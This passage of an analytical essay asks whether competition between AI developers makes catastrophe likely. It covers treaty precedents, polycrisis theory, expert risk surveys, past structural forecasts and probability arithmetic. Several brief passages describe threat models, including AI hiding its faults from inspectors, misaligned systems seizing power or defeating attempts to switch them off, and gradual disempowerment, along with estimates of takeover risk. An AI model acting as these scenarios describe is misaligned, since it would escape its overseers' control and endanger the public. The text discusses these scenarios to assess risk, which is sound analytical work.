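| Could outsiders detect cheating? | Yes, from air samples | Usually, with satellites and inspections | Hardly | They can see large data centres, but not what the computers are doing |
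| How many could produce it? | A small number of companies | A few states | Any state with good laboratories | A few companies, though others are months behind |

Of the cases in this table, AI looks most like nuclear weapons, as long as frontier models need huge data centres. Evaluators inside the companies could do some of what inspectors did at missile bases. If better algorithms let small groups build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, AI will look more like biological weapons, and an agreement without intrusive inspections would achieve very little.

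### Whether AI has a precedent

One objection to all these comparisons is that AI is too different. Unlike a reactor or a missile, an AI system might hide its faults from inspectors or design a better version of itself, and no earlier technology could have taken control away from people permanently. If so, we can learn little about superintelligence from the safety record of airlines.

This objection also weakens the case for expecting catastrophe. A. Nobody's claim that some company or government will always defect is a generalisation from how companies and governments have behaved. A pessimist can't rely on arms races to show that rivals never cooperate and then reject the Montreal Protocol as a precedent on the grounds that AI is unique.

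To know whether a real race is a prisoner's dilemma, we need evidence of what companies and governments want and how they respond to each other. Much of that evidence is historical, so a pessimist who replies that the argument comes from game theory still needs history.

The choice of comparison can still decide the answer. Someone who classes AI with regulated industries will expect competition to do little harm, someone who classes it with subprime lending will expect it to do a lot, and someone who classes it with arms races might start from Sample's 26%. None of these classes is obviously the right one, so a disaster rate taken from any one of them would mostly reflect the choice of class.

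It is safer to compare particular features, such as how long it takes to catch a cheat. In the Montreal Protocol case, it took about five years, which was fast enough because the ozone layer changes slowly. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years, and luckily nobody used its weapons. In Gan's model of three racing labs, the dangerous period lasts 18 months. If AI develops that quickly, an inspection system as slow as in either earlier case would catch a cheat only after the race was over.

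## Polycrisis analysis: how AI harms could combine with other crises

Polycrisis analysis is an attempt to work out how crises combine. A war, a recession and an AI accident could all happen within a few years, and each could make the others worse. Studies of arms races, accidents and financial crashes mostly look at one kind of danger at a time, as do models of an AI race. If polycrisis analysis is right, AI could contribute to a catastrophe that it wouldn't have caused alone.

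### Stresses, triggers and spread

Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and it became a buzzword at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2023. Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and other researchers have since given it a more precise meaning. Their model has three parts:

- A stress is a slow process that makes a system more fragile, such as growing debt.
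- A trigger is a sudden event, such as the failure of a bank.
- A crisis follows when a trigger hits a system that stresses have already weakened, and it harms many people quickly.

Before the 2008 crash, banks spent years trading securities based on overpriced housing, and they owned so many of each other's assets that one failure could spread. The collapse of Lehman Brothers then set off a global crisis. In a sounder system, the same bankruptcy might have hurt only Lehman's creditors.

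A crisis can spread from one system to another in several ways:

| Link | Example | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| One stress weakens two systems | An ageing population strains both hospitals and the economy | Automation strains both family incomes and trust in government |
| One trigger sets off two crises | Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted both energy and food | A cyberattack stops both electricity and banking |
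| Two stresses feed each other | Hunger deepens poverty, and poverty deepens hunger | Disinformation deepens distrust, and distrust helps disinformation spread |
| A stress in one system produces a trigger in another | Climate change brings people into contact with new animal viruses | Commercial pressure leads a company to release a dangerous system |
| A crisis creates stresses or triggers elsewhere | Covid increased inequality, and government spending in response set off inflation | An AI accident starts a financial panic |
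| Two crises make each other worse | War distracts governments from climate change, and climate disasters lead to conflict | A confrontation between the United States and China speeds up the AI race, which makes the confrontation worse |

The links in the last row form a feedback loop. Suppose each trip round a loop adds a fraction *f* of the harm that the previous trip added. The total is then 1 + *f* + *f*² + …, or 1/(1 − *f*), times the original harm. A loop with an *f* of 0.2 increases the total harm by 25%, while one with an *f* of 0.9 increases it tenfold. If *f* is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something weakens the loop. A weak loop adds little harm, so showing that a loop exists isn't enough to show that it matters.

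Connections between systems can also make small failures rarer and huge ones more likely. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If each has a 1% chance of falling in a year, about one falls every year, but they practically never all fall in the same year. Tying them together might cut the chance that any of them falls to 0.2% a year, but then they would all fall at once. The average number of falls would drop from 1 to 0.2 a year, but all 100 ladders would fall together about once every 500 years. A long period with few small failures is therefore weak evidence that a highly connected system is safe.

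### Metacrisis

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, goes further and argues that the world's crises share the same root, which he calls the "metacrisis". According to *Metacrisis*, an overview of the idea, the root causes include perverse economic incentives and "multipolar traps", which are much the same as Scott Alexander's Moloch. In a 2018 post that Emerge quotes, Schmachtenberger attributes all human-made catastrophic risks to rivalry and fragility.

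A polycrisis and a metacrisis can occur separately, and they require different responses. Two crises can have the same cause without affecting each other, and a volcanic eruption can worsen a recession even though nobody's incentives caused the eruption. A government worried about a polycrisis can try to cut the links between crises, for example by making sure hospitals can run without the power grid. If the problem is a metacrisis, the government has to change the incentives that cause the crises.

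Schmachtenberger thinks civilisation is heading for either a failure to coordinate that ends in catastrophe or authoritarian rule. He hopes for a "third attractor", a stable way of cooperating that avoids both. Unlike Alexander's proposed superintelligence, it wouldn't put anyone in charge of everything. Jonah, who compares the theory with AI governance research, reports that one of Schmachtenberger's examples is Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy.

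Metacrisis theory is the broadest version of the argument from political economy, since it covers climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. It is probably too broad to be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Bad incentives contributed to both the subprime mortgage crisis, which led to a crash, and the damage to the ozone layer, which led to a successful treaty. Arnscheidt and colleagues make the more modest claim that governments have done too little to change the incentives that lead companies and states to create global dangers.

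### A threat model without a superintelligent tyrant

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies the idea of polycrisis to AI. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from fairly mild assumptions. No single company or state dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has insatiable goals. He then sets out three claims:

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment, and greater concentration of wealth and power.
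2. Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined harm will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

His main argument for the second claim is that some harms make a society less able to deal with the others. Inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Frequent emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so they have less reason to use their influence to stop them. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

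Bales sees three routes from there to catastrophe. A small group could use AI to take lasting control, as in Carvalho's scenario. People could hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control of their economies and governments, which resembles gradual disempowerment. Or AI systems that would have failed against a healthy society could seize power from one too divided to resist.

Competition pushes people to hand over control to AI, but it matters less for disinformation and cyberattacks, since criminals could also misuse a monopolist's model. So even if Bales is right about the danger, competition may not be its main cause.

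The third claim is the hardest to support, because harms can make each other much worse and still fall far short of a catastrophe. Bales mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. If ten such attacks happened together and their interaction made the combined damage 100 times worse, the cost would be £92 billion, or about 3% of Britain's annual output, which would be a severe loss for Britain but not the collapse of civilisation.

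The model also requires governments to be too weak to deal with AI's harms, but at least some to be strong enough to impose a lasting dictatorship. Bales suggests that the weak and strong governments could be in different countries, or that a weak government could fall in a coup and be replaced by a strong dictatorship. Both are possible, but because the model allows states to become either weaker or stronger, it is hard to refute by watching what happens to them.

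Bales says that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, but he doesn't say that it is more likely than not. He compares his work to NASA's studies of how a space mission could fail.

### Many small disruptions

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the latter, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a modest shock triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

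Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The figures in the story aren't forecasts. The story is also an odd illustration of the theory, because blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a very healthy society. A better test would start with a shock that societies usually survive, such as the failure of one large bank.

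Damage accumulates only if people don't repair it quickly enough. Suppose a society can normally absorb a shock of size 100. Harms from AI reduce this capacity by 5 points a year, and repairs restore 10% of whatever is missing each year. The loss levels off at 50 points, where repairs match the damage. The society is then much more fragile, but it isn't getting worse. If the damage also cuts the repair rate to 5%, the loss levels off only at 100 points, so eventually almost any shock would be too much. An accumulative collapse is therefore much more likely if AI harms people's ability to solve problems, as Bales fears.

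Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but the same connections helped scientists share their findings and produce vaccines within a year, so it is poor evidence that people can't recover.

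### From job losses to weaker oversight

It is easier to judge a polycrisis argument by following one chain from start to finish. Here is one that draws largely on Bales, who argues for its links but doesn't measure them:

1. AI replaces workers faster than they can find new jobs.
2. Inequality rises, and more people compete for a limited number of elite positions.
3. Those who miss out turn against the people in power and win support from others who have lost income or status.
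4. The resulting conflict makes it harder for the government to pass laws, fund regulators and keep expert staff.
5. Weaker oversight makes it more likely that a company will release a dangerous AI system.

Bales takes the second and third steps from Peter Turchin, who has also forecast social instability, and from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The first step is uncertain because AI may create new jobs and raise the demand for work it can't do. Bales points out that unemployment could still rise for a while, since workers need time to learn new skills.

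The opposite of the fourth and fifth steps could also happen. People who lose their jobs to AI might vote for politicians who promise to control it, and most Americans already favour a slowdown. Some places also have little oversight to lose. The White House accord has no penalties, so political conflict in the United States might do more to prevent new rules than to weaken existing ones.

Even if every link is real, the whole chain may have a small effect. Here are some made-up probabilities:

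| Outcome | Without the previous step | With the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses lead to political conflict | 10% | 20% |
| Political conflict leads to weak oversight | 20% | 50% |
| Weak oversight leads to an AI disaster | 4% | 8% |

Each step at least doubles the chance of the next one. But if job losses affect AI disasters only through this chain, they raise the chance of a disaster by 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.04, or 0.12 percentage points, from 4.92% to 5.04%. The increase is small because, in the example, job losses usually don't lead to conflict, and oversight is often weak even without conflict.

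Defenders of the theory can reply that job losses would start many chains at once, and that some would form loops. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on how many chains there are and how strong they are, and we can't learn either from a diagram with lots of arrows.

### When two crises happen together

A simpler example has only one link. Suppose a serious political crisis has a 10% chance of happening in any year and an AI disaster has a 5% chance. If they are independent, both happen in 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, of years. If a political crisis triples the chance of an AI disaster to 15%, both happen in 1.5% of years. Other assumptions give very different results:

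| Effect of a political crisis on the chance of an AI disaster | AI disaster in a crisis year | Both in the same year | AI disaster in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides it by three | 1.7% | 0.17% | 4.7% |
| None | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Multiplies it by three | 15% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |

Tripling the risk in years of political crisis raises the overall annual chance of an AI disaster only from 5% to 6%, because such crises occur in one year out of ten. But if a disaster becomes a catastrophe only when the government is too divided to respond, the chance of a catastrophe triples, from once in 200 years to once in 67.

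We can't determine from the arithmetic which row is right, because the difference between 0.17% and 5% comes entirely from the assumed link. Similarly, the danger in the race models comes mostly from the assumed hazard.

### Crises that reduce other risks

The top row of the table describes a real possibility, because one crisis can make another less likely. AI companies need enormous sums to build data centres, so a recession could cut investment and slow the AI race. A frightening accident could lead to regulation, as the two 737 MAX crashes led regulators to ground the plane.

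Bales acknowledges that AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, that governments could use AI to become more capable, and that a polycrisis might make people warier of an AI takeover. He doubts that this caution would outweigh the damage to society's ability to respond. He mostly sets such effects aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. That makes sense when looking for possible failures, but anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe has to count the helpful effects as well as the harmful ones.

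The same event can reduce a risk in one way and increase it in another. Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, so AI companies that lose money in a recession might also become less careful. If a recession halves the number of powerful new AI systems but makes each one 50% more dangerous, total risk falls by a quarter. If each system instead becomes three times as dangerous, total risk rises by half.

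### Are crises really multiplying?

People may always feel that crises are multiplying, because they remember recent troubles vividly and forget how bad earlier decades were. In the 1970s, for example, oil shocks combined with high inflation and weak growth.

In *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (2025), Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues counted how often different shocks hit the same country in the same year, using records from 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. The shocks included storms, earthquakes, epidemics, banking crises, industrial accidents and armed conflicts. After 2000, the overlap between shocks levelled off or declined in every region.

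That is good evidence against the idea that crises had been piling up ever faster, but the data stop before Covid and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The study also counts shocks without measuring their severity, and its measure of overlap misses a crisis that starts in one country and spreads to another. So crises could have become more damaging or more closely connected even though the overlap stopped growing.

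An increase in overlap wouldn't prove much either, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of shocks. Three kinds of shock in the same country and year make three pairs, and six kinds make 15, even if none of them are related. The announcement of the study, Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025), says that shocks can amplify one another when they collide, which may well be true, but counting overlaps can't establish it.

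### Testing a link

Another objection is that the concept is too broad to test. Almost any two events have some causal connection, so people can call any bad decade a polycrisis. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Scott Janzwood reply in "Earth's Polycrisis Is No Mere Illusion" that the idea can motivate scientific research into how crises interact. This is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't evidence of what the research will find. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to build models of these feedback loops and check them against historical data.

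The theory becomes testable when someone predicts the strength of a particular link. For the chain from job losses to weaker oversight, researchers could compare later unrest in regions where AI replaced many workers with later unrest in similar regions where it replaced few. They could also track the budgets, staff and inspections of AI regulators before and after political crises in many countries. They would have to include crises after which oversight stayed the same or became stricter, because otherwise they would find only the cases that fit the theory.

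They would also have to rule out a common cause. Suppose international rivalry is intense in half of all years. In those years, the chance of a political crisis is 18% and the chance of an AI disaster is 9%. In calmer years, the chances are 2% and 1%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, and neither event affects the other. But AI disasters would happen in 8.2% of the years with a political crisis and only 4.6% of the years without one. Somebody who saw only those two figures might try to make AI safer by preventing political crises, which wouldn't work, whereas reducing the rivalry would.

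Testing the link between political crises and AI disasters directly would take a very long time. If the chance of disaster in each crisis year is 5%, there is a 60% chance of getting through ten such years without one. If crises triple the risk to 15%, that chance is still 20%, so ten crisis years without a disaster wouldn't settle the question. At one crisis year a decade, observing ten would take about a century. Researchers will probably have to study smaller and more common AI failures instead, and then argue that disasters follow the same pattern.

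## Forecasts: expert judgement and the record of structural predictions

Researchers cannot wait a century to count how often political crises lead to AI disasters, so some ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. Others try to predict the future from the structure of society, as Karl Marx did. Both methods matter here because the claim that competition makes catastrophe more likely than not is a claim about probability.

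### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

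One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between companies or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in this one.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who gave 10 points to minor harm, 45 to substantial, 30 to severe and 15 to catastrophic would have an average severity of 3.5. These are the five risks with the highest averages:

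| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | Chance with "pragmatic mitigations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Competition is joint first for severity but fourth of these five for the chance of catastrophic harm. The order is uncertain because the 95% interval for competition, 12.0% to 21.6%, overlaps with those of the other four. Misaligned AI, which isn't in the table, is at about 17%, almost the same as competition.

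The study's definition of a catastrophe includes anything that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, which is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output. It also includes harms that are harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. An AI failure could easily meet this definition without threatening civilisation, so the 16.6% isn't an estimate for the catastrophes the pessimists predict.

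The experts' estimates also don't show how much of the total risk comes from competition. If a company rushes out a system that then attacks a power grid, the same disaster could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The experts didn't estimate how many of these disasters would have happened without a race.

The last column gives estimates that assume governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and it is some evidence against the view that the race can't be stopped. The estimated risk from competition falls by 58%, compared with 39 to 44% for the three other risks with exact figures. One expert thought companies could calm the race by forming a shared insurance company and policing each other through it, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,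 a summary of the study, suggests that competition may help explain why some other risks stay above 10% even with mitigations. But different experts rated different risks, and each had to imagine what the mitigations would be. Some may have assumed an agreement to slow down, which the pessimists think won't happen.

All 272 experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of the experts, and competition wasn't in the top five.

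Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. The rest of the panel joined through other channels, including a public self-nomination form.

### Other surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, asked about a much larger disaster. Its survey of May and June 2026 defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median estimates from AI experts of the chance that AI causes one:

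| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. So it is consistent to expect a serious AI accident and still think a catastrophe is unlikely.

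We can use these figures to estimate how much risk a race adds. Suppose a race raises the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 70%. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the risk by 2100 rises from 4.4% to 7.6%. This estimate counts only the effect of speed. A race could also make progress at any given speed more dangerous, for example by encouraging secrecy.

In an older survey, from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard, whose mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who attend a talk about existential risk probably worry about it more than most, and AI had advanced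 a lot in the two years between the surveys.

In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), gave 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other, even after long discussions. When informed people differ by a factor of more than 150, the average of their answers is weak evidence of the true risk.

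### Individual estimates

Some of the most alarming estimates come from individuals or small groups. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

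Grey and Segerie list a probability of doom above 80% for Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to favour selfish AI, and 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They warn that people often leave out the time period and mean different things by "doom". For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human ...", which could include disasters that humanity survives.

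The 75% in Gan's model comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It is the chance that AI irreversibly takes over during the model's 18 months of full-speed development. The figure falls to about 40% if companies must make safety cases, which are documented arguments that their work is safe enough. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a limit on it.

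The group offers both figures "for the sake of example", not as survey results, and calls itself "highly uncertain". If we accept both, regulation lowers the estimate from 75% to 40%. The remaining 40% reflects how dangerous the group thinks the technology would be even with a good domestic law, and how little time it thinks America could take without losing its lead over China.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% with the most political will to prevent one to 75% with almost none. These estimates, too, are one researcher's judgements.

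The main estimates measure such different things that we shouldn't average them:

| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or similar harm from competition by 2030 | 16.6% (mean) | Survey of experts |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on progress (medians) | Survey of experts |
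| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | 5% (median) | Survey of researchers |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 50.5% (mean) | Survey of an audience |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover in a critical period | 75%, or about 40% with safety cases | One group's judgement |
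| Greenblatt | AI takeover | 7 to 75%, depending on political will | One person's judgement |

### Marx and the end of capitalism

Marx made the most famous prediction from political economy. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Friedrich Engels called the fall of the capitalist class and the victory of the workers "equally inevitable". In *Capital* (1867), Marx argued that competition forces every capitalist to invest in machines and expand, whatever their personal wishes. Large companies would swallow small ones, and the workers would grow poorer and more organised until they took over. Like the structural argument about AI, his argument doesn't require the people in charge to be wicked.

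Marx was right that huge companies would come to dominate many industries and that capitalism would keep having crises. But real wages in Britain rose by more than half in the second half of the 19th century, and communists took power in Russia and China, which were mostly agricultural, rather than in the richest industrial countries. Workers in the industrial countries won the vote, formed unions and got pensions and unemployment insurance, which made a revolution less attractive.

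*Capital* gives no date for the end of capitalism, so a defender can always say that it is still to come. In 1845 Engels had predicted an imminent revolution in England, but in 1892 he blamed that prediction on his "youthful ardour".

Marx identified real pressures but underestimated how people would respond to them. Predictions of an AI catastrophe could fail for the same reason if companies and governments react to warnings about the race. They would have to react faster, though, because workers had decades to win their reforms and could try again after each defeat.

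### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. It predicted that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within 100 years, probably followed by a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity. In the standard scenario, industrial output per person peaks early in the 21st century. Other scenarios, with different policies, avoid a collapse.

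These predictions were much more precise than Marx's, since the model produced a curve for each quantity. But the authors didn't give the scenarios probabilities, and they said the curves showed general behaviour and were not exact forecasts.

In 2008, Graham Turner, an Australian scientist, compared the scenarios with 30 years of data and found that the standard one fitted best. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with a newer version of the model and found that two scenarios fitted best. In one, the world starts with twice the resources and pollution eventually causes a collapse. In the other, new technology prevents a collapse, although growth still slows.

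The two scenarios are nearly identical for past decades, so we couldn't determine from half a century of data which was right. A good fit during the years of growth is evidence that the model describes growth well, but not that a collapse will follow. Similarly, models of an AI race could correctly predict the companies' spending, secrecy and speed for years and still be wrong about whether the race ends in catastrophe.

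### Turchin and American instability

In 2010 the scientist Peter Turchin wrote in the journal *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing political instability in the United States and Western Europe. He pointed to stagnant wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, rising public debt and too many graduates competing for elite jobs. American political violence had also peaked roughly every 50 years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so he expected another peak around 2020.

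Turchin's forecast seems to have been right. Huge protests followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, some of which became riots, and a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast in 2020 and found that demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States and in several Western European countries.

This is the best of the three predictions, because it named places and a decade and came true. But it is only one success, and Turchin judged it himself. He hadn't said how much instability would count or how likely it was. Covid, which he didn't predict, may also have made 2020 more turbulent. Suppose a decade this turbulent had an 80% chance of happening if his theory was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. Someone who thought the theory had a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 67%.

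Turchin also predicted instability, not collapse. The United States didn't have a civil war or lose its government. A theory can be good at predicting that pressure will grow without being able to predict how bad the result will be.

### Tetlock's forecasters

Three famous examples are a poor guide to how good experts usually are, because we remember the predictions that came true spectacularly or failed embarrassingly. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected thousands of predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts between the 1980s and 2003. The average expert did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain didn't.

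Tetlock found that forecasters' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their politics. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who combined many ideas and changed their minds more easily. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term predictions in their own field. Somebody who explains the whole future of AI with competition, capitalism or Moloch is thinking like a hedgehog, and so is somebody who thinks that markets always fix safety problems.

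Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a tournament that American intelligence funded from 2011, the best amateurs, called superforecasters, were reliably better than other forecasters. But most of their questions were about the next year or so, and Tetlock thinks experts' accuracy falls towards chance on questions about five years ahead. So the superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low estimates of AI risk seriously, but it doesn't show that they can make accurate forecasts for 2100. The AI experts know more about the technology but have no comparable forecasting record.

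Tetlock's results also give no reason to assume that catastrophe is unlikely. If experts are bad at predicting the long-term future, confident optimists should be less confident too.

### From structure to probability

To get from a race to a catastrophe, at least three things have to happen. Rivals fail to restrain each other, safety work then falls short, and the failure becomes catastrophic. We can multiply their probabilities as long as each one assumes that the previous steps have already happened. Here are two sets of made-up numbers:

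| | Rivals fail to restrain each other | Safety falls short | The failure becomes catastrophic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimates | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Higher estimates | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

We assume in both rows that restraint will probably fail, but the totals are very different. Raising only the first number in the top row to 90% would increase the total from 8% to 9%, and even a certain race would increase it only to 10%. Raising only the last number to 70% would increase the total to 28%.

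Political economy is very relevant to the first number, because models of a race, past treaties and the negotiations of late 2026 all bear on whether rivals can restrain each other.

It can provide only part of the answer to the second question. Competition affects how much time and money companies spend on safety, but how much they need to spend depends on how hard alignment is.

The third number depends mainly on the technology, including how capable the system is, how quickly it can improve itself, and whether people can still switch it off. Politics can also affect it, for example if a government has already put AI in charge of its weapons. But we can't work out from companies' incentives whether a misaligned system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

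Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses this method. He multiplied six probabilities, including an 80% chance of strong incentives to build the dangerous kind of AI, and got about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Treating those incentives as certain would have raised the result only to about 6.4%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Political economy is more influential if it also determines how much effort goes into safety. A table by Charbel Raphael combines five levels of effort with takeover risks that have the same range as Greenblatt's:

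| Plan | Chance of this scenario | Risk of takeover | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (most effort) | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E (almost none) | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 38.15% |

If the structural pessimists are right and only plans D and E are possible, in the same proportions as before, the total rises to 52.5%, making a takeover more likely than not. The total exceeds half only because the risks in the third column are already high. If each of them were half as large, the same pessimism about politics would give 26%.

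### Many routes and repeated exposure

Pessimists can fairly reply that the 8% covers only one route to disaster. AI could also lead to a war, a permanent dictatorship or gradual disempowerment. If there were five independent routes with an 8% chance each, the chance of at least one disaster would be 34%.

The routes probably aren't independent, though. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be extremely powerful and hard to control. If it does, each of the five routes has a 40% chance of leading to disaster, and otherwise none of them does. Each route still has an 8% chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster is now only 18%. Saeri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Eighteen of their risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. If those risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause such harm would be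 at least 85%, but the experts didn't estimate that combined probability, and the risks are likely to be correlated.

A stronger reply is that companies will build many generations of AI, and a small risk can become a large one if they keep taking it. The AI Futures Project estimates that its 40% figure corresponds to an average risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, three such independent risks would produce a combined risk of 42%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

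How quickly the risk adds up depends on why it is 8%. If each generation of AI independently has an 8% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten generations is 57%. But if there is a 10% chance that this kind of AI is dangerous, in which case each generation has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, and it is otherwise harmless, the chance over ten generations is only 10%. The first generation still has an 8% chance of causing a disaster, but surviving the first few would be strong evidence that this kind of AI is harmless.

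The truth is probably somewhere in between. Surviving one generation of AI is some evidence about the next, but later systems will be more capable and may fail in new ways. Companies may also learn to make them safer. Competition could keep the risk from falling by leaving companies too little time to learn between generations, but here too, how much time they need depends on the technology.
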